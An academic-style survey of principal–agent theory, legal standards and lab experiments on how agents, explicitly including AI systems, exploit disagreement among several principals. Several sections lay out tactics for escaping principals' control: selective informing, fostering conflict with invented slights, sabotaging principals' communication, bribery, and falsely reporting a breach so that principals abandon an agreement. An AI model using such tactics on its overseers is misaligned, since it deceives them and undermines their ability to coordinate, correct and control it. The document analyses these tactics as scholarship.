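# How agents use disagreement among their principals to gain discretion

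## What it means for an agent to exploit its principals' disagreement

An agent is a person, organization or AI system that acts for somebody else, and a principal is a person or body entitled to direct it. Many agents have more than one principal. A government agency may take instructions from both a minister and a legislature, and a company director acts for shareholders who may want different things. Economists and political scientists study such arrangements under the names "common agency" and "the multiple principal problem". Some of their work examines disagreement among principals, which may leave the agent freer to follow its own wishes.

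Suppose the head of a factory inspectorate has to decide how many surprise inspections to carry out each year. The minister sends a letter of instruction asking for 200, while the legislature passes a resolution calling for 600. The head thinks 450 is about right and orders that many. Both the minister and the legislature are displeased, but neither can overturn the decision alone, because rewriting the inspectorate's statute or dismissing its head requires the consent of both.

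The head has discretion over the number. Discretion is the range of choices an agent can make without a principal reversing the choice or punishing the agent, whether or not anyone granted that range. Here it runs from roughly 200 to 600. If the minister and the legislature had both wanted 400, they could have imposed it, and the head's view would have mattered very little.

### Principals, discretion and autonomy

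According to Hawkins, Lake and colleagues in *Delegation under anarchy*, a principal must be able both to grant an agent authority and to take it back. Newspapers, campaign donors and interest groups can influence an agent, but under this definition they are third parties. Some economic models count anyone who can change the agent's incentives as a principal. The narrower definition is more useful here because an agency head who rallies a trade union against the minister is gathering outside support, not obeying a second principal.

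The minister and the legislature are multiple principals, because each directs the inspectorate separately. A board is a collective principal, because its members must agree among themselves before they direct the agent as one body. In *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, Tierney (2008) describes the European Commission as an agent with multiple principals, since it answers to both the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament. His examples of a collective principal include NATO's North Atlantic Council, whose members must agree unanimously to change the terms on which a military commander serves them.

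The difference determines what an agent may properly ignore. An agent that follows the board's last decision despite one member's complaint is doing its job, because a single member's complaint is not an order. The minister's letter is an order even if the legislature opposes it. Tierney complains that political scientists often treat each member of a collective principal as a separate principal, which makes ordinary obedience look like defiance. Many arrangements are mixed. The legislature is itself a collective principal, and it must act jointly with the minister to amend the statute, even though the two send their instructions separately.

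Hawkins and colleagues reserve "discretion" for leeway that a principal deliberately writes into the agent's terms, as when a commander orders a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics open. They use "autonomy" for the range of independent action that remains once the principal has set up its controls. By these definitions, the inspectorate's head gains autonomy rather than discretion from the quarrel.

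Other authors define autonomy differently. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon's *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* sorts the definitions into three groups. Formal modellers, the dominant group, define autonomy as how far an agency can depart from its principals' preferences without the principals preventing or punishing it. They usually measure it by the set of policies the principals will not or cannot overturn, which is close to discretion as defined above.

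Scholars who write historical case studies mean something bigger by autonomy. For the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, an agency is autonomous when it has wishes distinct from those of politicians and organized interests, and acts on them over a long period without anyone checking or reversing it. He thinks an agency needs unusual organizational capacity and a broad coalition of supporters to become autonomous. He writes that discretion "is only a bare tendril of autonomy". A third group of scholars, who mostly study European parliamentary systems, divides autonomy into many kinds, such as managerial, financial and legal. Caughey and colleagues find this approach rather legalistic, because an agency's freedom on paper can differ a good deal from its freedom in practice.

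In their own definition, an autonomous agency forms its goals independently, by a process that could have led it to differ from its principals. It also has the capacity to achieve those goals, which takes resources as well as freedom from veto, reversal and punishment. An agency that escaped the legislature's control but fell under an industry lobby's would not be very autonomous by this definition, though it might have a great deal of discretion in relation to the legislature.

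How a study defines autonomy affects what it can find. Formal models normally take everyone's preferences as given, so an agency that has persuaded its legislature to share its preferences looks the same as one that does what the legislature wants. Caughey and colleagues regard such persuasion as the deepest form of autonomy. They criticize Carpenter's definition because it requires an agency's preferences to differ from those of the politicians, which means an agency would stop counting as autonomous once it had persuaded them.

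### Four ways to gain from a disagreement

Disagreement does not always help the agent. In *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, Simmel argues that a servant who depends wholly on two opposed masters suffers badly, since each demands all his effort and blames him for what the other made him do. A servant with some freedom of action benefits instead. Medieval vassals, for example, could hold land from several lords, which gave them security against each one. An unfree man, who had only one master, lacked this protection.

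In the mildest case, an agent uses the discretion its principals' disagreement leaves it and does nothing to gain more. Somebody has to pick a number, and the head who picks 450 in good faith is only using that discretion.

Playing principals off against each other takes more effort. The agent uses one principal's support to resist another's direction. The head cites the minister's letter when the legislature presses for 600 inspections, and the legislature's resolution when the minister presses for 200. Both documents are genuine and the principals already disagreed, so the head decides only when to use each document.

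An agent can also influence what its principals know, or how hard it is for them to restrain it. Selective informing means giving principals different information, or withholding it from some of them, to influence what they direct. The head might show the minister only the accident figures, which support more inspections, and show the legislature only the cost figures, which support fewer. If this succeeds, both move towards 450 without seeing all the figures. The head then gets the number it prefers, even though it has hardly any discretion on the formal definition.

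Building a constituency, like selective informing, changes what the principals are willing to order. A constituency is an outside group whose support makes restraining the agent politically damaging for a principal. The head might cultivate a trade union and an association of injured workers, so that any minister who cuts inspections faces a public row. Caughey and colleagues trace the idea through several decades of work on American agencies and warn that agencies that gain freedom from politicians often become captured by other interests.

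Fostering conflict means acting to create or deepen disagreement among the principals. For example, the minister and the legislature may both be moving towards agreement on 400 when the head lets a committee chair believe that the minister's staff have been mocking her resolution. The talks collapse, and the head can again choose any figure from 200 to 600.

In a later essay, *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, Simmel drew a similar distinction between the third party who profits from a quarrel and the one who "instigates the difference intentionally", but conceded that in reality the two are "not always separable". His instigators are mostly rulers, conquerors and rivals for office. The Venetian government, for instance, gave high titles to young or minor nobles, waited for the older families to take offence and break the peace, and then confiscated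 the offenders' estates. A subordinate who tried this on his superiors would have less power than Venice and more to lose if they found out, so examples of rulers dividing their subjects are poor evidence that agents divide their principals.

### Why intent is hard to establish

Suppose the agency head tells the legislature that the minister has ordered a cut in inspections. The head may be appealing for protection, honestly answering a direct question, or making a report that the statute requires. The legislature gets angry in every case, so an observer who sees only the testimony and the anger cannot tell why the head spoke.

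In the 1990s, France and Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, complained that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq were too aggressive, but the inspectors carried on. Tierney argues that they only appeared defiant, because they were following the last mandate the Council had agreed on as a body, and its members were too divided to agree on a new one. How much freedom the inspectors had is also disputed. Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had earlier written that the inspectors had little autonomy because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. That is hard to reconcile with Tierney's argument in the later article that Washington could do very little to shape the inspectors' behaviour or their reports.

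An agent so obedient that its principal never reverses or punishes it looks identical to an agent that no principal can control, a point Caughey and colleagues repeat from the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins. Deliberate troublemaking may leave even less evidence. Simmel thought that the skilled instigator keeps his distance and guides the conflict "by merely invisible threads". A missing paper trail is therefore weak evidence that an agent did not stir up a conflict, though it is no evidence that it did.

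### A legal standard

One can compare an agent's conduct with a rule even when its motive cannot be determined. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains a suitable rule, drawn from US common law. Section 8.06 covers an agent who acts for more than one principal in a transaction between them, such as a broker who represents both the buyer and the seller of a house. The agent must deal with each principal fairly and in good faith. It must tell each that it also acts for the other, and disclose all other facts that it knows or should know would reasonably affect that principal's judgment. It need not disclose facts that the principal already knows or has said it does not wish to know.

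This rule does not literally govern the inspectorate. A minister and a legislature are not buying from or selling to each other, and a public official's duties come mainly from statute. The legal concept of agency is also stricter than the one social scientists use. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that a relationship counts as agency only if the agent owes loyalty, acts subject to the principal's control and represents the principal. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not agents of the state's people, partly because they "answer to no one". For officials and AI systems, section 8.06 is a standard for comparison, not binding law.

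By this standard, the head who orders 450 inspections has done nothing wrong, as long as each principal knows the other's instruction and the facts behind the choice. Openly playing the principals off against each other may also be acceptable. The head can disclose the minister's letter by reading it aloud to the legislature, but it would be false to call the letter a prohibition if it only gives advice. Sending accident figures to one principal and cost figures to the other clearly fails the standard.

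Section 8.06 is less directly relevant to constituencies, but section 8.05 forbids an agent to use or communicate a principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's, so a head who leaked the minister's draft budget to the union would violate it. An agent who invents a slight to keep its principals divided is not acting in good faith, but one who truthfully tells both of them about a real difference has done what the rule requires, even if they then quarrel and the agent is glad of it.

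One gap in the standard is that Section 8.09 obliges an agent to comply with all of a principal's lawful instructions but doesn't rank two principals' instructions when they conflict. DeMott's account helps a little, because an agent must interpret an instruction as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time, so it may not choose whichever reading suits itself. Confidentiality can also conflict with disclosure, since the legislature may want to know what the minister said in private. Finally, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duties, but only to a specific act or a foreseeable type of act, and only after the agent discloses the material facts. A minister's vague instruction to "handle the legislature as you see fit" would probably not excuse hiding the accident figures.

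### Four questions to put to a study

Research on this subject ranges from equations to archives to tests of language models. Four questions make the results easier to compare.

1. Did the principals disagree before the agent acted? If they did, the agent can at most have used or deepened the disagreement. If they did not, it may have created it. A study that records disagreement and discretion only once, at the same moment, cannot settle the order of events.

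2. What did the agent do? Many studies observe a divided set of principals and a free-looking agent, and nothing in between. They can support a claim about discretion that division leaves to agents. They cannot show that an agent worked to obtain it.

3. Did the agent's discretion grow beyond what united principals would have allowed? The comparison is with united principals, who sometimes delegate generously. The Security Council was united in 1991 when it let the inspectors in Iraq choose additional sites to inspect, so their later freedom to pick sites was not in itself a product of the Council's divisions.

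4. What else could explain the result? The agent may have had a legal duty to speak, or an earlier mandate that nobody had changed. Its principals may not have cared enough to intervene. It may also have fallen under the control of a lobby, in which case somebody else is using the discretion.

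## What formal models predict

A formal model of delegation specifies what each party wants, what each can do and the order in which they act, and these assumptions are used to derive each party's best choice. In models with several principals, the agent has discretion for different reasons, so the predictions differ about whether it would gain by setting its principals against each other.

### Blocking an override

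An agent's decision can survive because its principals cannot agree on a replacement. Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, modelled how the president, Congress and the law together constrain American agencies. In their spatial model, policies are points in a space, and each party prefers points closer to its own favourite. The model is deliberately simple and omits the hidden information, rewards and audits that are central to the later model in Gailmard (2009), *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*.

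In a simple example of blocking, policies range from 0 to 100. One principal wants 40, the other wants 60, and the agent wants 80. The agent chooses first, and the principals can replace its choice with any other policy only if both consent.

If the agent chooses any policy above 60, whether 80 or 61, both principals would rather have 60, so they override it. At 60 the nearer principal has what it wants and refuses any change. Every policy from 40 to 60 is safe from being overridden, because moving it in either direction would make one of the principals worse off. The agent therefore picks 60, the safe policy closest to its own favourite. If it tried 65, it could end up with a policy it likes less than 60. The farther principal could propose 56, and the nearer principal would accept, since 56 is 4 away from its favourite and 65 is 5 away.

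If the far principal moves from 40 to 20, the safe range doubles from 20 points to 40, and so does the agent's discretion as most formal modellers measure it. But the agent still picks 60 and gains nothing. If instead the near principal moves from 60 to 70, the safe range runs from 40 to 70 and the agent gains 10 points.

The principals move further apart in both variations, but the agent gains only when the nearer one moves towards it, so conflict alone does not benefit the agent in this model. Even a complete reconciliation may be harmless, because if the far principal moves to 60, the agent still gets 60. The agent loses when the nearer principal moves away from it, for instance when the two principals settle on 50. It therefore has a reason to discourage the nearer principal from compromising, which an outsider could easily mistake for a general preference for conflict.

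The head of the factory inspectorate wanted 450 inspections, while the principals wanted 200 and 600. The head could already choose 450 without being overruled, so more disagreement between the principals would not have helped, but a settlement at 400 would have meant 50 fewer inspections than the head wanted.

Disagreement instead reduces the agent's discretion when either principal can act alone. Suppose each can strike down the agent's choice without the other's consent, and doing so restores an old policy of 50. The principal who wants 40 will tolerate anything from 30 to 50, and the principal who wants 60 will tolerate anything from 50 to 70. Both tolerate only 50, so the agent has no discretion. If both principals wanted 60, both would tolerate 70, and the agent could choose it. An agent in this position would therefore hurt itself by stirring up disagreement between its principals.

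Many real agencies face a mixture of the two rules. Changing a statute takes joint consent, but Gailmard points out that a single congressional committee can give officials perks or abuse as it sees fit. An official whose policy is safe from override may therefore still face hostile hearings over it.

The example also assumes that the principals know each other's wishes and can negotiate without trouble. If the trouble of agreeing on an override were as bad for each of them as losing 5 points, the agent could hold 65, because returning to 60 would no longer be worth it. An agent could therefore gain by making talks between its principals slower or more awkward, without changing what either wants.

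### Monitoring that nobody pays for

Principals can lose control of an agent even when they agree on everything. Suppose an audit costs 6 and is worth 4 to each of two principals. The audit is worth doing because their combined gain is 8, but a principal who paid for it alone would lose 2. Each would rather the other paid, so neither audits the agent.

Gailmard includes this problem in a fuller model. An agent carries out a project for two legislative committees that both want it done cheaply. The cost depends on how hard the project is, which only the agent knows, and on the agent's effort, which the committees cannot see. Each committee first decides whether to buy an audit that may reveal the difficulty. Both committees see the results of any audit, whoever paid for it. Each then offers the agent its own rewards, and the agent decides how hard to work.

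If audits are perfectly reliable, the committees neglect them when the price is more than an audit is worth to either committee alone but less than it is worth to both together. In the example, this is any price between 4 and 8. A committee chair who enjoys publicity for exposing waste may help. If the publicity is worth 3 to the chair, the audit is worth 7, so the chair will pay 6 for it. But the range of prices at which audits are neglected then shifts to between 7 and 11.

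Better audits can also make the problem worse. Suppose that knowing the difficulty is worth 10 to each committee and an audit costs 2. If an audit succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a second one adds 2.1 to the expected gain of the committee that buys it. This is more than the audit costs, so both committees buy one, and their joint gain after costs is 14.2. If the success rate rises to 75 per cent, a second audit adds only about 1.9, so one committee stops buying and the joint gain falls to 13. Gailmard proves that such drops can occur even when the committees always settle on the best outcome available to them.

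The number of principals also affects how hard the agent works. If a principal does not know how difficult a project is, paying generously for effort on hard projects tempts agents with easy ones to claim that theirs are hard too. The principal therefore accepts less effort on hard projects than it would otherwise want. Two principals acting separately each make this reduction in full and ignore the harm to the other, so the agent's effort on hard projects falls further than it would under one principal.

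In a simplified version of Gailmard's equations, the principals bear shares s1 and s2 of the project's cost, and r is the reduction that one uninformed principal would make. The marginal cost of the agent's effort then equals:

- s1 + s2 when the principals know the difficulty;
- s1 + s2 − r when they do not know it but act as one;
- s1 + s2 − 2r when they do not know it and act separately.

If the shares add up to 1, r is 0.2 and the agent's cost of effort is half the square of the effort, effort is 1, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. A successful audit raises effort back to 1 even with two separate principals, so the agent's slack depends on the principals' ignorance as well as their number.

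The agent does nothing to cause this neglect. In the model, it cannot mislead each committee into thinking that the other is handling the matter. Gailmard suggests several remedies for the principals, including trading favours for oversight work and having party leaders enforce it. If the two principals in the first example could bind themselves to contribute 3 each, both would be better off and the agent would be audited.

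### Rewards that cancel out

Principals who do watch the agent may still reward it badly. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies several principals who simultaneously and independently try to influence one agent. Together, the principals pay no more than necessary for the action the agent takes, but it may be the wrong action. Bernheim and Whinston prove that separate principals get an efficient action only if a united group could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost, in which case hidden effort would cause the group no loss.

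Avinash Dixit applied this kind of reasoning to government in his 1996 book *The Making of Economic Policy*, which Gailmard cites as an explanation for the weak financial incentives common in public bureaus. Suppose a minister wants inspections and the legislature wants detailed reports. Each offers the inspectorate 10 for an hour on its own task and takes back 8 for an hour on the other's task, because that hour could have gone to its own. The inspectorate earns a net 2 for an hour on either task, so it loses little by doing as it likes, even though both principals offer strong incentives.

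The working paper *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which particular results trigger further checks. Principals who want different things would then coordinate their rewards, and the agent would come to see its tasks as complementary ways to earn income. This works only if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as the agent grows richer, which would be hard to verify for a real official.

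In some models, divided principals watch an agent more closely. In Anesi and Buisseret (2023), *Collective Screening*, a group makes joint offers to an agent who has private information. The members value an agreement differently, and their values change over time, so each member worries that others will control later offers. Learning about the agent narrows the members' disagreements over what to offer and makes losing control less harmful to each of them. Each member therefore wants to screen the agent more. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* contains a similar result for negotiations with an outside party. Every member of the group favours tougher offers than it would make alone, partly because the other side's response reveals how determined that side is.

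These results are compatible with Gailmard's because the principals are organized differently. His committees act separately and can rely on each other's audits. The group members have to make a joint offer, so each has a stake in what the others will later believe. Rivalry between separate principals could also encourage audits, if each suspected the agent of favouring the other and would pay for an audit to find out. Field evidence on the number of overseers is needed to show which effect is stronger in practice.

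### Telling two principals the same thing or different things

An agent that knows more than its principals can also try to influence them through what it tells them. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two states of the world is true and two receivers who don't. The sender makes a claim, and each receiver then chooses between two actions, one suited to each state. The claims are cheap talk, meaning that they do not directly affect the sender's payoff, bind no one and cannot be verified. Each receiver wants only to match her action to the true state.

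For the inspectorate, the two states might be that factories have become dangerous (state 1) or that they are safe (state 2). The minister must decide whether to raise the inspectorate's budget, and a legislative committee must decide whether to open an inquiry into why the inspectorate let conditions deteriorate. Each step makes sense only if factories are dangerous.

The head's payoff as sender has two parts, one from each receiver. The head gets v1 from the minister if the minister chooses correctly in state 1, and v2 if the minister chooses correctly in state 2. The committee's equivalents are w1 and w2. A receiver who chooses wrongly gives the head zero, so a negative value in either state means the head would rather that receiver chose wrongly in that state.

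A private claim to the minister is credible only if v1 and v2 are both at least zero, since otherwise the head would want to lie in one of the states. A private claim to the committee is credible only if the same is true of w1 and w2. A public claim reaches both receivers, so a lie misleads both, and honesty requires v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 each to be at least zero. A head who would be honest with each receiver in private will also be honest in public, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. However, a head who is honest in public would not necessarily be honest with each receiver in private.

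Suppose that v1 = 3, v2 = −1, w1 = −1 and w2 = 3. Whether or not factories are dangerous, the head wants a bigger budget and wants to avoid an inquiry. The payoffs below assume that the listeners believe what they hear.

| Who hears the claim | True state | Head's payoff from the truth | Head's payoff from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister alone | Dangerous | 3 | 0 |
| Minister alone | Safe | −1 | 0 |
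| Committee alone | Dangerous | −1 | 0 |
| Committee alone | Safe | 3 | 0 |
| Both together | Dangerous | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Both together | Safe | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0 |

In private, the head would always tell the minister that factories are dangerous and the committee that they are safe, so neither would learn anything. In public, both hear the same statement, and the loss from misleading one outweighs the gain from misleading the other. The head therefore tells the truth whether factories are dangerous or safe. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their own example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

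Mutual discipline is one of five possible cases. The payoffs in this table are invented to illustrate each of them.

| Case | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Public sums | Where honest talk is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | With either receiver in private, and in public |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | With the minister in private, and in public |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Only in public |
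| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | Only with the minister in private |
| No communication | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 6, −2 | Nowhere |

Subversion explains why some frank conversations have to be private. A referee may write a less honest letter of recommendation if the candidate will read it, and heads of state who negotiate in front of their voters may only posture. The same relationship can produce discipline or subversion, depending on the stakes. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that can speak honestly to investors but always wants to scare off a potential competitor. The competitor can believe the firm's public statements if investors matter more to the firm, but nobody can believe them if the competitor matters more.

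These results suggest that selective informing is much less powerful than it sounds. A minister who understands the head's incentives will ignore a private warning that the head would have given whether or not it was true, and will act on what she already believed. The head can only deceive listeners who trust too much. If the minister and the committee both believed what they heard in private, the head would earn 3 in either state, compared with 2 for being honest in public. Laboratory experiments can test whether people are that trusting.

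The argument applies only to claims that nobody can check. Accident figures that the head shows only to the minister can be genuine and still mislead by what they leave out. A minister who knows that other figures exist can ask for them, but one who does not may have no reason to be suspicious. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which might keep agents honest when a lie would benefit them now.

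### When silence pays

Even when honest public talk is possible, the sender sometimes prefers to reveal nothing, depending on what the receivers would do without useful information. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The minister might think it worse to underfund a dangerous industry than to overspend on a safe one, so she raises the budget when in doubt. The committee might think a needless inquiry worse than a missed one, so it opens no inquiry.

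With the payoffs from the mutual-discipline example, silence now gives the head 3 in either state, because the budget always rises and the inquiry never opens. That is one more than the head would get from honesty in public, and as much as from successful lying, without having to lie to anyone. If both receivers lean towards believing that factories are dangerous, silence earns the head 2 when they are right and 0 when they are wrong. The head then does at least as well by telling the truth.

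Farrell and Gibbons call the receivers' defaults incoherent when one acts as if the first state were true and the other as if the second were. Both receivers can be rational, since they may fear different mistakes. In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate would stay for a decent chance at it but leave if she knew she would not get it, so the boss, who wants to keep both, says nothing.

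When the defaults are coherent, Farrell and Gibbons expect the truth to come out wherever honest talk is possible. The sender can argue that he would have no reason to make the claim if it were false, and the receivers cannot dispute this. When the defaults are incoherent, a sender who benefits from silence does not want to make that argument. He may even refuse to speak in public while talking freely in private without saying anything meaningful. An agency head who always finds a reason to avoid joint meetings would fit this pattern, but so would one who was protecting a confidence.

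### More information and more listeners

With only two states, a sender must either reveal everything or reveal nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the state be any number from 0 to 1. The sender wants both receivers to choose an action equal to the state. Each receiver prefers an action equal to the state plus a fixed amount, her bias. In their basic example, all states are equally likely, and everyone's loss is the square of the distance from their preferred action.

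In private, the sender can tell each receiver only as much as he could if the other did not exist. In public, he behaves as though he faced one receiver with the average of the two biases. He can convey no information once the relevant bias (the receiver's own in private, the average in public) reaches 1/4 in either direction. If the biases are 0 and 1/2, he can tell the unbiased receiver everything in private but can tell neither receiver anything in public, because the average is 1/4. If the biases are −1/2 and 1/2, he can tell neither receiver anything in private but can reveal the exact state in public, because the average is zero.

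Opposition between principals can help an agent by making it believable. If both principals have a bias of 1/2, no communication is possible and the agent's expected loss is 2/3. If one principal's bias is −1/2 instead, the agent can tell the truth in public and its expected loss falls to 1/2. An agent might welcome this kind of disagreement, but it gains by fully informing its principals rather than by withholding information.

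A sender who combines public and private messages can sometimes do better still. In Goltsman and Pavlov's example, the two receivers have biases of 0 and 1/4. The sender first announces publicly whether the state is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, he privately tells the unbiased receiver the exact figure. His expected loss is about 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public arrangement and 0.146 for the best purely private one. The private message is credible because the public announcement limits the lies he can tell afterwards.

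In the two-state model, talk that is credible to each receiver in private is always credible in public. McLean (2008), in the master's thesis *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, adds a third state and finds cases where each receiver can learn something in private but neither can learn anything in public. This might happen to someone seeking money from two sponsors who share an aim but have opposite views on how to pursue it. McLean also lets the sender choose between public and private talk after learning the state. The choice itself can reveal information, but when there are at least three possible states, the sender can sometimes benefit from being able to choose.

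A sender with more than two listeners can also choose which of them hear a message together. Habu (2023), in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, considers a politician who is committed to one of three issues and wants as many votes as possible. Each voter cares about a single issue and votes for the politician only if sufficiently convinced that she is committed to it. If she spoke to each voter privately, she would claim to be committed to that voter's issue, so none of them would believe her. If there is one voter for each issue and all three issues seem equally likely, she can truthfully name her issue to all the voters at once. She gets one vote whichever issue she names, so she has no reason to lie.

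Suppose there is a fourth voter who also cares about issue 2. Voters put the chances of the three issues at 20, 60 and 20 per cent and need to be 70 per cent sure. Naming issue 2 in public would win two votes and naming any other issue would win one, so every politician would be tempted to name issue 2. Habu's solution is to hold two meetings, each with one of the issue-2 voters and one of the others.

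At the meeting of issue-1 and issue-2 voters, the politician names issue 1 if she is committed to it and issue 2 otherwise. A listener who hears "issue 2" now thinks it 75 per cent likely that she is committed to issue 2, because she is in 60 of the 80 chances that lead her to name it. That is enough to win a vote. The other meeting works the same way, with issue 3 in place of issue 1. Whatever her commitment, she gets one vote at each meeting, or two in total, compared with the one she could guarantee in public.

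This selective informing works on perfectly rational listeners, but only if the politician keeps the groups apart. Anyone who heard what she said at both meetings could work out her issue exactly, and the scheme would fail. It also becomes less useful as voters grow more sceptical. In the limit, each meeting must contain voters who care about every issue, so the politician gains nothing over speaking to everyone at once. Farrell and Gibbons also study listeners who do not share what they hear, as do Goltsman and Pavlov. Goltsman and Pavlov note that their results can survive when listeners are free to talk, but only if each ignores what the other says.

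### Agents that create the division

In the models of blocking, auditing and cheap talk, the principals' wishes are fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can exploit a disagreement but cannot start one. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) studies a third party who would lose if two players cooperated and who tries to stop them. It examines several tactics, including sabotaging the players' communication, bribing them and penalizing them, in two standard games, the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

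A stag hunt is a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but dangerous to attempt alone. Two principals who want to rein in an agent could easily face one. Suppose each gains 5 if both move against the agent, a principal who moves alone loses 3, and one who stays out gets nothing. Each should move only if she thinks the chance that the other will join her is above 3/8.

Even when the principals want the same thing, the agent can keep them from moving against it by making each doubt that the other will join in. It might delay a letter or schedule two crucial meetings for the same day. If it can also impose a penalty of 2 on anyone who moves against it, the confidence each principal needs that the other will join rises from 3/8 to 5/8. The agent can also bribe one principal to stay out by paying her a little over 5. If the other principal hears of the bribe, she will stay out too.

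The repeated prisoner's dilemma can model two principals who have a standing agreement, such as not to make private deals with the agent. Suppose each earns 3 in every round that both keep the agreement and 1 when both break it. A principal who breaks it alone earns 5 in that round, but the other never cooperates again. The agreement holds as long as each principal values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If the agent offers a single bribe of 2 for breaking it, the required fraction rises to two-thirds. Patient principals would refuse the bribe, but a minister who expects to lose office next year might take it.

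Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, analyse a leader who takes from some people and gives part of the proceeds to others in return for their support. In theory, repeated interaction may do little to stop such a leader. Cason and Mui also use laboratory experiments to test what happens when those affected can communicate.

How well these tactics would work for an agent depends on what it controls. Posner and colleagues apply their analysis to subjects such as imperialism, labour law and antitrust, where the divider is often an employer, an empire or a dominant firm that can use money or force. The head of an inspectorate cannot fine a legislature, and bribing a minister is a crime. Interfering with communication between principals is more realistic, because they often hear about each other through the agent.

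In the stag hunt, the principals can defeat sabotage with one reliable conversation in which each convinces the other that she will act. Such a conversation would not defeat a bribe of more than 5, because the bribed principal would stay out even if she knew that the other would act. Under a standing agreement, each principal also needs to know whether the other has kept her word so far, because the threat to retaliate depends on it. An agent that supplied this information could falsely report a breach, and the principals would then end the agreement themselves.

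## Laboratory experiments with people

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, an agent can mislead its principals in private only if they trust it too much. Laboratory experiments can measure how trusting people are because the experimenter sets everyone's payoffs and knows which messages are true. Researchers who study real agencies can rarely do either.

### One sender and two receivers

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students in four sessions of 12. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported heads or tails and could lie. A receiver read the message and chose between two actions, one that paid her if the coin had landed heads and one that paid her if it had landed tails.

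The students played in pairs for 18 rounds, then in threes for the next 20. In the three-person games, the sender had to send the same message to both receivers. Each of these games combined two of the pair games, so comparing them shows the effect of adding a second receiver. Students changed partners and roles at random every round, so they could not build reputations.

One combination is a case of mutual discipline, like the inspectorate head's position between the minister and the committee. The sender always earned more in one pair game if the receiver acted as if the coin had landed tails, and in the other if the receiver acted as if it had landed heads. Senders told the truth 43 per cent of the time in the tails game and 63 per cent in the heads game. The theory predicts 50 per cent, at which messages carry no information. In the combined game, the sender earned 30 points for telling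 the truth if both receivers believed it, but only 20 for lying. Senders told the truth 94 per cent of the time in that game.

The table below covers all five of Farrell and Gibbons's cases. A receiver trusts a message when she takes the action that would be right if it were true. All figures are percentages of messages.

| Case | True, private to receiver 1 | True, private to receiver 2 | True, public | Receiver 1's trust, private → public | Receiver 2's trust, private → public |
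|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97 | 96 | 100 | 97 → 98 | 97 → 97 |
| One-sided discipline | 96 | 72 | 92 | 97 → 97 | 56 → 17 |
| Mutual discipline | 43 | 63 | 94 | 81 → 95 | 85 → 92 |
| Subversion | 97 | 72 | 80 | 97 → 22 | 56 → 69 |
| No communication | 72 | 63 | 56 | 56 → 55 | 57 → 70 |

In the private versions of the tails and heads games, receivers trusted 81 and 85 per cent of messages, far more than was justified. In the pair games where the sender always wanted them to be wrong, they trusted 56 and 57 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that a conflict of interest is harder to notice when it arises in only one of the two states.

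An agent's private claims may therefore mislead most when its interests partly overlap with the listener's. The minister and the head agree whenever factories are dangerous, so the minister could easily forget that the head would ask for the money even if they were safe.

### How receivers misjudged the other audience

Comparing each three-person game with the two pair games inside it gives ten comparisons. Senders' honesty matched the theory's predictions in all ten, and receivers' trust did so in eight. The receivers' result is less impressive than it appears, because the theory predicts no change in six of the comparisons, and Battaglini and Makarov count any statistically insignificant difference in those six as a success. In the four where the theory predicts a change, receivers changed as predicted in two and senders in all four.

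One of the receivers' two failures was minor. In mutual discipline, receiver 2's trust moved in the right direction, from 85 to 92 per cent, but the rise was too small to be statistically significant.

The other failure came in one-sided discipline, where the sender earned 25 points if receiver 1 was right and 15 if receiver 2 was wrong. Because the first reward was larger, senders told the truth 92 per cent of the time. Receiver 2 should have trusted them, but did so for only 17 per cent of messages and usually did the opposite of what an honest message implied, so the sender often earned both rewards.

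Battaglini and Makarov conclude that receivers focused on their own relationship with the sender and partly ignored the other audience. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a receiver who completely ignored the other audience should have behaved as she did in the pair game, where trust was 56 per cent. Whatever the cause, the sender profited from misplaced suspicion without misleading anyone. Similarly, a committee that knows how much the head dreads an inquiry might dismiss an honest public report because it forgot that the minister's presence gives the head a reason to be honest.

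Subversion also produced too much suspicion. The sender earned 10 points if receiver 1 was right and 15 if receiver 2 was wrong, so the theory predicts that public messages will carry no information. Honesty fell from 97 per cent in private with receiver 1 to 80 per cent in public, but receiver 1's trust fell from 97 to 22 per cent. She would have done much better by believing every public message. An agent who has to speak in front of a hostile principal may thus lose more credibility with a friendly one than its dishonesty would justify.

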